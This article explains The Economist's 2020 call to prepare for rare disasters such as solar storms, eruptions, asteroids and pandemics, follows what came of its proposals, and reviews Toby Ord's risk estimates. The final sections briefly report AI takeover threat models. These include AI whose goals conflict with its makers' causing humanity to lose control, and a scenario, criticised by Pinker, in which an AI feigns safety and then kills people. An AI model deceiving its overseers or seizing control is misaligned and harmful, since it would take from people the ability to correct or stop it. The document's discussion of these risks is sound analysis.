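# The Economist's 2020 call to prepare for catastrophic and existential risks

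## What The Economist published in June 2020 and what it argued

The Economist is a London weekly that covers politics, business and science for an international readership. In its issue of 27 June 2020, six months after the first reports of covid-19, it urged governments to prepare for disasters that are unlikely in any one year but enormous when they come, such as pandemics, solar storms and giant volcanic eruptions. It drew on the small academic field that studies catastrophic and existential risk. Researchers in that field often argue from the value of a very long human future, but The Economist mostly argued from the ordinary prudence that leads a household to insure against fire.

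### The articles and their setting

The leader, The Economist's term for an unsigned editorial giving the paper's opinion, was headlined "Politicians ignore far-out risks: they need to up their game", or "The next catastrophe" in print. *The world should think better about catastrophic and existential risks* was the briefing, a long unsigned article that reports and explains one subject, often in support of a leader. Readers often mistake it for the leader, perhaps because the headline sounds like an editorial's. In print it was headlined "What's the worst that could happen?". The science section added *New diseases are inevitable. Ensuing global calamities are not*, which was headlined "Pandemic-proofing the planet" in print.

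The briefing went online on 25 June, judging by the web address in Portilla's Spanish-language summary, *What's the worst that could happen?* (2020). On 30 June The Economist released a special podcast episode on how to prepare for "the gravest threats with the longest odds", and who could do it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University described the coverage as a front-page story and said two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Rumtin Sepasspour, were interviewed. Of the two, the briefing names only Sepasspour.

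By then, covid-19 had infected nearly 10m people and killed almost 500,000, according to the science article, and The Economist thought the death toll would probably reach seven figures. Confirmed deaths passed half a million the day after the issue's date. MPR News' *Number of confirmed COVID-19 deaths worldwide climbs past 500,000* (2020) put the total at 500,108, using data from Johns Hopkins University.

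The briefing also drew on a recent book, *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It was published on 5 March, according to the EA Forum's entry on the book. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to start, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.) The Economist took its definition of existential risk from Ord, along with his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity loses its future within a century. The leader mentions neither Ord nor artificial intelligence.

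### Existential and catastrophic risk

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an irreversible worldwide collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. Ord deliberately excludes even "new dark ages", terrible as they would be, because people might recover from them.

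A catastrophic risk is a risk of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in damage, from which humanity would recover. Other writers define the term differently. *Apocalypse Next* (2024), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think-tank in London, defines a global catastrophic risk as a possible event with a worldwide impact that is "utterly disastrous and long-lasting". This definition sets no upper limit on the harm, so it would also include extinction.

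The two categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The briefing says a natural disaster such as a super-eruption like Yellowstone's, 630,000 years ago, could qualify as existential because it could end civilisation, though probably not the species. On Ord's definition, the end of civilisation would be existential only if the survivors could not rebuild, and the briefing does not discuss whether they could.

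A formula shows why recovery matters so much. It comes from the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here W is society's welfare over all future time, E is the average over possible futures, c_t is consumption at time t, u converts consumption into wellbeing, and ρ is the discount rate for later years. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In an ordinary catastrophe c_t drops and then recovers, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later term is zero.

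How bad that is depends on what the later terms are worth, which is partly an ethical question. Longtermists hold that the welfare of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. According to The Economist's briefing, many academics who worry about existential risk count trillions of possible future lives as equal in worth to present ones, and conclude that even a minuscule reduction in the risk is immensely valuable. An economist who discounts the future gets a very different answer. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life now outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries away, according to the Australian Treasury lecture.

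The dispute hardly matters over a couple of decades. At the same 5%, a life 20 years from now still counts for about 38% of a life today, and a government comparing two hazards over the same 20 years can discount both alike. That is why catastrophic risks, as The Economist observes in its briefing, fit the calculations politicians already make better than existential risks do. The Economist could ask for action on catastrophic risks without asking anyone to accept longtermism, and it closes the briefing by telling readers that they need not believe in trillions of happy descendants, only that some things in the future are worth protecting.

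Existential risk also matters to people who are not longtermists, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. The Australian Treasury lecture cites work by the economist Charles Jones on the existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

### The leader's argument

The leader's case for preparing starts from the premise that rare disasters are certain to come eventually. If a disaster has a fixed chance p of striking in any year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. An event with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of striking within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 4,600 years.

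The premise holds for recurring hazards. Nobody can do the same calculation for a weapon or a machine that does not yet exist, and The Economist conceded in the briefing that such hazards present "a harder problem". Even when a hazard is certain to occur eventually, a finance minister needs to know its yearly rate and the size of the damage to decide what to spend this year.

The Economist also argued in its leader that governments ignore these events even when foresight takes few resources. Its example was covid-19. In February 2018 experts convened by the World Health Organisation put "Disease X", an unknown pathogen that would emerge from animals and travel along trade routes, on a list of dangers to public health. Such a pathogen appeared less than two years later, as The Economist recalled in the science article.

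The briefing attributes the neglect to habit. People expect the future to resemble the past and prepare for what they have lived through, so places that suffered badly from SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, had generally coped better with covid-19. The Economist listed Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, and added South Korea, which had an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. This explanation is plausible, but the five places also differ from the rest of the world in wealth, geography and government, so they are weak evidence about causes. If the explanation is right, it is discouraging, because no serving official has lived through a truly novel disaster and only argument will get anyone to prepare for one.

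The leader argues that neither academics nor firms will do this work in place of governments. Scholars can identify a hazard, but publishing a paper does not provide a monitoring service, let alone a plan for evacuating a region. A firm has reason to protect its own plant but little reason to protect everybody else. Economists call this a public-goods problem. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses it as the inequality MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the benefit to society of a further unit of effort M to reduce a risk exceeds the benefit to whoever pays for it. The lecture is about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to lesser disasters that cross borders.

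The same problem applies to governments, which complicates the leader's argument. A country that pays for a global network to spot new viruses protects its neighbours too, so each treasury has some reason to wait for another to pay. Showing that firms will not act is therefore not enough to show that states will. The Economist in effect answers with a moral claim, made in the leader's subheading, that preparedness is one of the things that governments are for.

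The Economist made two modest requests, to watch for the hazards and to decide beforehand how to respond to a warning. Neither step prevents an eruption or a solar storm, but together they reduce the harm by giving officials time to act and a plan to follow. The two depend on each other, and The Economist admitted in the science article that some public-health systems could not act on an early warning if they got one. The briefing's subheading, that plans and early-warning systems "are always a good idea", is therefore too strong if taken literally, since money spent on a warning that nobody can use is wasted.

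The Economist argued that any additional money for monitoring should go to dangers that few people are watching. To the objection that climate change and nuclear war matter more, and that ministers have limited attention, it replied that both are already watched closely. Climate scientists could use better data on methane sources and soil moisture, but their subject is well studied. Nuclear powers spend a great deal of time monitoring one another, and the organisation behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network of seismometers and other detectors that makes a secret test effectively impossible.

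This point about monitoring is sound, but it does not show that the neglected hazards are more dangerous or that governments have dealt with the familiar ones. Monitoring does not itself dismantle warheads or cut methane emissions. As the briefing reports, Ord rates nuclear war and climate collapse as more likely than natural disasters to become existential.

### Cheney's 1% rule

The briefing uses a story about Dick Cheney, the American vice-president from 2001 to 2009, to show how uneven official attention is. The story comes from Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 intelligence advisers told Cheney that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar. When they began to debate how likely it was that the man had offered help with a bomb, Cheney interrupted. He said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani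 scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a bomb, America had to respond as though it were certain.

New wars followed, along with a Department of Homeland Security and warrantless surveillance. The Economist did not recommend the rule. It warned that treating every perceived 1% risk so vigorously would transform the world without necessarily making anyone safer. But it objected to the inconsistency, because officials barely think about some other risks of similar size. If Cheney had been weighing a 1% chance of losing a city over 20 years, then disasters that kill millions and cost trillions about once in a millennium put a comparable number of people and amount of capital at risk, and perhaps deserve to be taken as seriously. Sepasspour makes the same point in the briefing: "Governments need to think about security as just one category of risk."

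The briefing does not do the arithmetic, but it is short. The figures here are illustrative. Take a city of 5m people and a 1% chance of losing all of them within 20 years:

0.01 × 5,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths

Now take a natural disaster with a yearly chance of one in 1,000. Its chance of striking at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If it would kill 2.5m people, then:

0.02 × 2,500,000 = 50,000 expected deaths

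The two risks therefore have the same expected toll, so a government that spends heavily on one and almost nothing on the other needs some other reason for the difference.

The Economist used 1% as the chance of losing a city, but Cheney's 1% was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda. A city would be lost only if that help produced a working bomb and somebody set it off. If the chance of both, given such help, were one in five, again for illustration, the expected toll of the nuclear plot would fall to 10,000, and the neglect of natural disasters would look worse than the briefing suggests.

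However, equal tolls do not show whether officials do too little about volcanoes or did too much about terrorism. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give reason to suspect the latter. They describe an experiment by other researchers in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 fine, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. On this account, dread makes people neglect probability, and terrorism is a dreaded risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein's own test, on cancer from arsenic in drinking water, had similar results, but its groups had only 13 to 20 Harvard students each.

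Expected deaths also leave out what a response costs and whether it works. Suppose a programme would cut either toll by a tenth, saving 5,000 expected lives. That is $200,000 per life if the programme costs $1bn, and $20m if it costs $100bn. Governments often judge such spending by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If the typical person would pay $5,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of saving one life is $5m. The programme would pass that test at $1bn but fail it at $100bn, although the hazard and the expected deaths are the same.

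The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote the dread paper with Richard Zeckhauser, had already raised this objection to Cheney's rule in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which the philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed in the London Review of Books in 2008. The objection is that the rule takes too little account of the downsides of acting, which can include "substitute risks", new dangers that the precaution itself creates. Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq, which the 1% rule would justify on only a small chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. He put the Iraqi dead at tens or hundreds of thousands. Even the middle of that range exceeds the 50,000 expected deaths in the illustration. Satellites, blood tests and contingency plans are far less likely to do harm on that scale, so The Economist's proposals could withstand this objection if they are cheap and they work.

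## Solar storms, volcanoes, asteroids and pandemics: the proposals and what came of them

Whether monitoring and planning are cheap and effective depends on the hazard. The best test since 2020 was the strong solar storm that hit the Earth in May 2024, when warning satellites and emergency plans were already in place.

### Solar storms

A coronal mass ejection is a burst of charged particles from the Sun. If it hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. These currents enter transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks. Transformers run on alternating current, and an extra, slowly changing current can magnetise the iron core beyond its limit during half of each cycle. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding metal and heats it, sometimes enough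 to ruin the transformer. An overloaded transformer also disturbs the voltage, so a region can lose power even if no transformer is ruined.

A blackout of that second kind may last only hours, as one did in Quebec in 1989, but ruined transformers take much longer to replace. The Economist reported in its briefing that a replacement typically took six to 12 months, because manufacturers build each large transformer to order and few countries have the factories. It suggested stockpiling spares and installing more backup generators.

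Very large solar storms are usually compared to the Carrington event of September 1859, when some telegraph networks ran without their batteries. The briefing put the odds of another at about one in ten per decade, and the leader put them at "better than 50:50" this century. These figures are consistent, because odds of one in ten per decade imply about a 65% chance of at least one such storm in a century (1 − 0.9^10), and a 57% chance over the 80 years that remained in 2020.

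The one-in-ten figure is uncertain. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted two curves to the record of past storms. A power law, under which giant storms are relatively common, gave a 10.3% chance per decade (95% confidence interval 0.9–18.7%), and a lognormal curve gave 3.0% (0.6–9.0%). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that studied the risk, had criticised an earlier, widely quoted estimate of 12% for assuming a power law without testing it.

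*Extreme solar events* (Cliver et al., 2022) compares several studies and finds average waits between Carrington-size storms of 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93. EarthSky reported a study led by Sandra Chapman of the University of Warwick that put the chance of such a storm at 0.7% a year. The table converts these estimates to a common scale, assuming that storms occur at a constant rate.

| Estimate | Chance per decade | Chance per century |
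|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 10% | 65% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 66% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 26% |
| Chapman's study, via EarthSky | 7% | 50% |
| Cliver and colleagues, median wait | 10% | 66% |

The Economist's odds are near the middle of the published range, but the leader's claim is wrong if the lognormal curve is correct. The historical record fits the higher figures better. Cliver and colleagues found evidence of three storms of about this size, in 1859, 1872 and 1921. However, the estimate for 1872 is based partly on where people saw the aurora, and no storm since 1921 has matched them.

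A storm's overall strength is also a poor guide to the damage in any one place. Cliver and colleagues cite measurements from a Finnish gas pipeline in 2003, when a fairly ordinary storm in October induced 57 amps and a much stronger one in November induced only 24.

The storm of May 2024 was the largest for over 20 years. Horne, Angling and colleagues (2026), in *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm*, call it a one-in-12.5-year event and Carrington a one-in-100-year event. Olson (2026) reports in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* that North America's grid stayed stable and served all its connected customers. Olson works for NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability standards, and says early notice from forecasters let operators take more precautions.

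New Zealand provides better evidence that planning helps. Its grid operator, Transpower, measures induced currents at more than 80 transformer locations and had worked with academics on a plan to protect the transformers most at risk. The plan can cut the currents by up to half in some areas. Horne and colleagues report that Transpower used it during the storm and had no outages. Nobody knows what would have happened without the plan, and the storm was too small to show much about how the grid would fare in a Carrington event.

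Britain had no serious trouble either, but nobody knows how close it came. It measured the currents at only three sites, all in Scotland, where the highest reading was 14 amps. A computer model estimated a peak of 68 amps at a substation in Cornwall, but England and Wales had no instruments to check this. Nobody has established what level of current would cause a blackout.

### Warning satellites and spare transformers

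In 2020 America's early warning of solar storms came from DSCOVR, a satellite about 1.5m km from the Earth in the direction of the Sun. The Economist said it gave between 15 minutes and an hour of warning, depending on the storm's speed. The warning is shortest for the fastest storms, which tend to be the most dangerous. Particles moving at 400km a second take about an hour to travel from the satellite to the Earth. The 1859 eruption reached the Earth in about 17 hours, an average of about 2,400km a second. At that speed the warning would be about ten minutes.

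Forecasters can see an eruption leave the Sun much earlier. In May 2024 Britain's Met Office issued its first briefing nearly six hours before the first ejection arrived. But a storm's severity depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field, which forecasters cannot measure reliably until the particles reach a satellite. Horne and colleagues want researchers to aim to forecast severity reliably two to three hours ahead.

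DSCOVR was also less dependable than the briefing suggested. It had returned to service only in March 2020 after about nine months offline, according to SpaceWeatherLive's *Welcome back DSCOVR* (2020). In the meantime, forecasters had relied on ACE, a satellite then 22 years old. A software fault took DSCOVR offline again in July 2025, according to *DSCOVR Processor Reset* (2025) from NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency. ACE was already the main source of data by then.

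A purpose-built replacement, SOLAR-1, launched in September 2025 and entered service on June 10, 2026 (NOAA, *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026*, 2026). Two days later it went offline for 14 hours (NOAA, *SOLAR-1 in Safe Hold*, 2026). In July, a fault in a reaction wheel, which helps point the spacecraft, took it offline for another nine and a half hours, according to a second NOAA notice with the same title. ACE remains the backup (NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, *Solar Wind Data and Display Changes*, 2026).

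SOLAR-1 can deliver pictures of an eruption within 30 minutes, whereas older research satellites can take up to eight hours, according to PreventionWeb's *NOAA’s SOLAR-1 enters new era of space weather monitoring*. The faster pictures help with early forecasts, but SOLAR-1 cannot lengthen the final warning because it is about as far from the Earth as DSCOVR. A small satellite called HENON, due to launch in early 2027 towards a point ten times farther away, could extend that warning to nearly three hours, according to Space Daily's *In early 2027, a shoebox-sized CubeSat called HENON will set off* (2026).

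The satellites have improved, but the wait for transformers has grown. A draft of *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the American president on infrastructure, cites lead times of 120 to 210 weeks. Even the lower figure is more than twice the longest wait in The Economist's briefing. The council proposed a "strategic virtual reserve", which Utility Dive describes as a promise that the government will buy transformers if manufacturers' orders slow. This would encourage firms to build factories, but it is not a stock of spares ready for use after a storm.

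The transformer shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that supplies could fall well behind American demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). A trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25% (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Neither estimate allows for a solar storm, which would add to demand when utilities had no spares.

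### Volcanoes

A giant eruption can cool the whole world because its sulphur gas forms tiny particles in the stratosphere that reflect sunlight. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, made the following summer so cold that harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America. Researchers can use the residue these particles leave in ice sheets to work out how often such eruptions occur, but not when to expect the next. In 2022 the volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani wrote in Nature that the chance of an eruption of Tambora's class or larger this century was about one in six. That is roughly one in 550 a year, so such eruptions are more frequent than the once-a-millennium disasters that the briefing compared with terrorism.

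The Economist favoured watching volcanoes by satellite, including those that seem dormant. Radar interferometry can show where magma is pushing up the ground by detecting small differences between radar echoes recorded on separate satellite passes. Researchers at the University of Bristol were training machine-learning systems to recognise the signs. According to the briefing, very large eruptions would be fairly easy to anticipate, but their exact size and effects would not.

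A warning would let people near the volcano leave, but it would not stop the cooling. Most of the people at risk from a second Tambora might live thousands of kilometres away and depend on harvests that fail, so governments would also need plans for food stocks and trade. The Economist found little planning of any kind for an eruption this large.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are the success story in The Economist's briefing. When people began to worry about them in the 1980s, astronomers had found only about 100 of the near-Earth objects big enough to disturb the climate, out of an estimated 1,000 based on models. By 2019 only about 43 remained to be found, and none of the known ones was on course to hit the Earth. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate where it will be instead of worrying about asteroids in general, although finding it does not make it safer.

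Attention had moved to smaller asteroids and to ways of deflecting them. The Economist called NASA's DART mission exciting, but doubted that spending $300m on it was the best way to reduce deaths in future catastrophes. It thought early-warning systems for pandemics were "a much better bet".

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 32 minutes, well above the 73 seconds required for success. The test showed that a spacecraft could shift a small asteroid, but it did not resolve The Economist's objection, which was about value for money.

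A scare in early 2025 gives some support to putting detection first. NASA briefly estimated a 3% chance that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032. Further observations cut the chance to almost nothing within weeks, so no deflection mission was needed. Deflection would have been very important if the observations had instead confirmed the danger.

### Pandemics

The Economist's science article proposed three layers of defence against new diseases. Scientists would first catalogue the animal viruses that might infect people. They would also monitor blood samples from people in places where new diseases are most likely to emerge, and use what they learned to start developing drugs and vaccines before an outbreak. The plan came from Peter Daszak, then head of the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, and his colleagues.

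The model for the catalogue was PREDICT, a project that America's aid agency, USAID, began in 2009. Over about a decade its scientists worked with local teams in 30 countries, took around 170,000 samples from people and animals, and discovered 1,200 viruses from families that can cause epidemics. More than 160 were coronaviruses. The researchers estimated that mammals and birds carry between 700,000 and 2.6m unknown viruses from such families, so PREDICT had found less than 0.2% of them.

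The Global Virome Project was a proposal to find most of the remaining unknown viruses in ten years for $4bn. A smaller version, focused on the riskiest countries and species, might collect 70% of the data for $1bn. On those figures, the remaining 30% would cost $3bn, which is a strong argument for the smaller version. When The Economist wrote, nobody had agreed to fund either version.

One objection is that a catalogue would not show which virus to fear. The science article acknowledged that viruses with the potential to infect people outnumber those that have done so by about a thousand to one. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in Nature in 2018 that money would be better spent on watching for infections in people.

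Others object that virus hunting is itself dangerous, because a researcher might catch a virus in a bat cave or one might escape from a laboratory. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has added that if researchers tested which viruses could cause a pandemic and published the results, malicious people would learn which ones to make.

Supporters reply that these viruses are already reaching people. The Economist reported that in parts of China where researchers found new coronaviruses, residents' blood contained antibodies that suggested regular exposure to some of them. A few trained people taking samples add little to that exposure, and the results can help villagers protect themselves, for example by changing how they butcher wild animals. This reasonably answers the worry about fieldwork, but it does not address laboratory accidents or the publication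 of dangerous findings. Monitoring human blood largely avoids both problems, because it looks for infections that have already happened.

Covid-19 provided mixed support for developing treatments in advance. The Economist's example was remdesivir, which researchers had identified as promising against coronaviruses before the pandemic. It helped hospital patients modestly at best. Vaccines did much better. Several used a method of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had developed on the MERS virus, which was already well known, and cataloguing unknown viruses contributed little to their success.

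Political support for virus hunting has since collapsed. USAID started a $125m successor to PREDICT in 2021 but ended it early, in 2023, and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025. The American health department suspended the EcoHealth Alliance's funding in 2024 and in January 2025 barred it and Daszak from federal funding for five years. The department said EcoHealth had failed to properly supervise and report on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a partner in its work on bat viruses. The decision did not settle the origin of covid-19, which remains in dispute.

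International rules have advanced further. Members of the World Health Organisation adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without America, which was leaving the organisation. The agreement commits countries to better prevention and surveillance. The hardest question was how to ensure that countries that provide samples of a dangerous virus get a fair share of the resulting vaccines. Negotiators left that to a separate annex, which governments had to settle before they could begin ratifying the agreement.

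Detection was only part of the problem in 2020. Many rich countries lacked protective equipment, tests and plans for a surge of patients, as noted in the Australian Treasury lecture.

### Who is responsible

The Economist complained that national leaders do not know who is responsible for such risks. Congress partly addressed this with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues wrote the assessment at RAND, a research institute, and the government published it in late October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so unlike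 Ord's definition, it leaves out a permanent collapse.

The assessment covers six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. This list comes from a summary reposted in Argentina as the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. The list does not include solar storms, with which The Economist opened its briefing.

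The act also calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test it. It gives a president somebody to ask about catastrophic risk in general, but the homeland security secretary does not control the main remedies. The Department of Energy, for instance, handles transformer policy, and NOAA, part of the Department of Commerce, runs the warning satellites. In 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the energy department set out plans and timetables for dealing with the transformer shortage. The department only partly agreed.

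A worst-case scenario for space weather informs Britain's national risk register, but responsibility for acting on that scenario is still spread widely. Horne and colleagues make 14 recommendations to four departments, covering science, energy, transport and defence. The first is for the grid operator, the network companies and the generators to work out how much induced current each type of transformer can safely take. New Zealand had assessed the danger level for its own transformers before the storm of May 2024.

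## Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate and the briefing's doubts about AI

Most of The Economist's briefing covers solar storms, volcanoes and asteroids, but Ord thinks natural hazards add almost nothing to the chance that humanity loses its future. He thinks nearly all of that chance comes from technologies that people have built recently or may build soon.

### How Ord reached one in six

Ord begins with humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a constant chance r of ending the species in each century, its chance of lasting this long was (1 − r)^2000. At r = 1% that is about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly much lower. On this evidence alone, Ord puts it below about one in 2,000 a century. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, and in a 2019 paper Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall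 used that longer record to lower the likely limit to roughly one in 9,000.

The record covers even undiscovered natural hazards, because our ancestors lived through those too. There is no such reassurance about nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or about future inventions, so Ord had to rely on judgment for these. He explained his estimates in March 2020 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Each estimate is the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

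| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with its makers' | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1m | 0.0001% |
| All natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
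| All risks | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The rows do not add up exactly to Ord's total because he rounded them and because the total includes a few per cent for other technologies and unforeseen dangers. AI alone makes up more than half of the total.

Ord reached a 10% estimate for AI by multiplying two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity will lose control of its future. He argued that humans control what happens to blackbirds and orangutans because humans are more intelligent and better at working together, so a more intelligent rival could take that position from them.

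Ord's estimate rises from one in 10,000 for natural pandemics to one in 30 for engineered ones because an army or a doomsday cult could design a germ to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often does not help them do so. He thinks relatively little of the risk comes from laboratory accidents with viruses that researchers have made more dangerous, because these viruses are not very different from wild ones.

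Ord guesses that the chance of existential catastrophe would be about one in three if the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He halves that to one in six because he expects people to act once near misses have shown them how powerful the technologies are.

Even at a risk of one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving another ten centuries is only (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Ord therefore thinks the present period, which he calls the Precipice, can last only a few centuries before people either reduce the risk or succumb to it. If they succumb, they would lose their own lives, all future generations, and every tradition they had tried to hand on.

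In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that provided about 45% of the funding for work on arms reduction had stopped funding it.

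For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes but no clear rise or fall in the overall risk. He called covid-19 a warning shot, but Britain and America then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. This casts some doubt on his estimate, because he had halved the risk in the expectation that warnings would make people act.

### Whether the case needs longtermism

The Economist gave about a dozen paragraphs of its briefing to solar storms, volcanoes and asteroids, and only two to what might be done about AI and engineered pathogens. It reported Ord's ranking correctly, but it was interested in catastrophes short of extinction. A solar storm that wrecks power grids could kill a great many people without threatening the species.

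The two interests can lead to quite different spending. Ord was surprised and alarmed to learn that none of the methods for deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to end humanity, because an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. A government worried about ordinary catastrophes would reasonably start with the smaller asteroids, which hit the Earth far more often.

Simple arithmetic supports The Economist's view that nobody needs longtermism to care about these risks. Ord reckons that almost anyone would have to concede at least a one-in-1,000 chance this century that something like a runaway AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. If that means extinction, and the world's population is the 7.8bn of 2020, then:

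0.001 × 7,800,000,000 = 7,800,000 expected deaths

This calculation leaves out future generations, but it treats the disaster as if it would happen immediately. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, many of those 7.8bn people will have died of something else first, which might halve the figure. It would still be far larger than the 250,000 deaths expected over a century from a natural disaster that kills 2.5m people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

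This arithmetic also makes The Economist's choice of hazards harder to defend. If even Ord's minimum is right, a reader who does not care about the far future should still worry more about AI than about volcanoes. The Economist could reply that nobody can calculate the risk from AI, as it wrote in the briefing, or that nobody knows what to buy to reduce it. The second reply is better, because a government can find out what a spare transformer costs and what it does.

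Longtermism makes a bigger difference to the comparison between a disaster that would kill nearly everyone and one that would kill everyone. A plague that killed 99% of 7.8bn people would leave 78m alive. If only the present generation counts, extinction is about 1% worse than that plague. To a longtermist it is enormously worse, provided the plague's survivors could rebuild.

### Objections to Ord's reasoning

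Many critics complain that such probabilities are invented. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) makes fun of "P(doom)", the common shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI. If all the considerations are too much to keep in one's head, he asks, "why not just make up a number"?

Ord admits that the numbers are subjective and says he kept them apart from the scientific estimates in his book. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about risks and call them only "serious" or "severe", because readers could not tell whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. He warned in the book against treating the figures as objective or precise, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the concern that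 readers may remember the figures and forget the warning.

Some other estimates are less than a tenth of Ord's. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but after months of discussion the two groups had barely converged. Ord's figures should be somewhat higher because they include permanent collapse and cover a longer period, but that hardly explains the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and his 10%.

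Newer forecasts differ just as widely. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reported that experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasted this with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The same month Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The psychologist Steven Pinker remains sceptical of all such forecasts. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticises a well-known scenario in which an AI pretends to be safe, makes everyone rich and then kills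 them with biological weapons.

The results of surveys of AI researchers depend heavily on the question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and the answers suggested that it was not extinction, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely may still worry more about misinformation.

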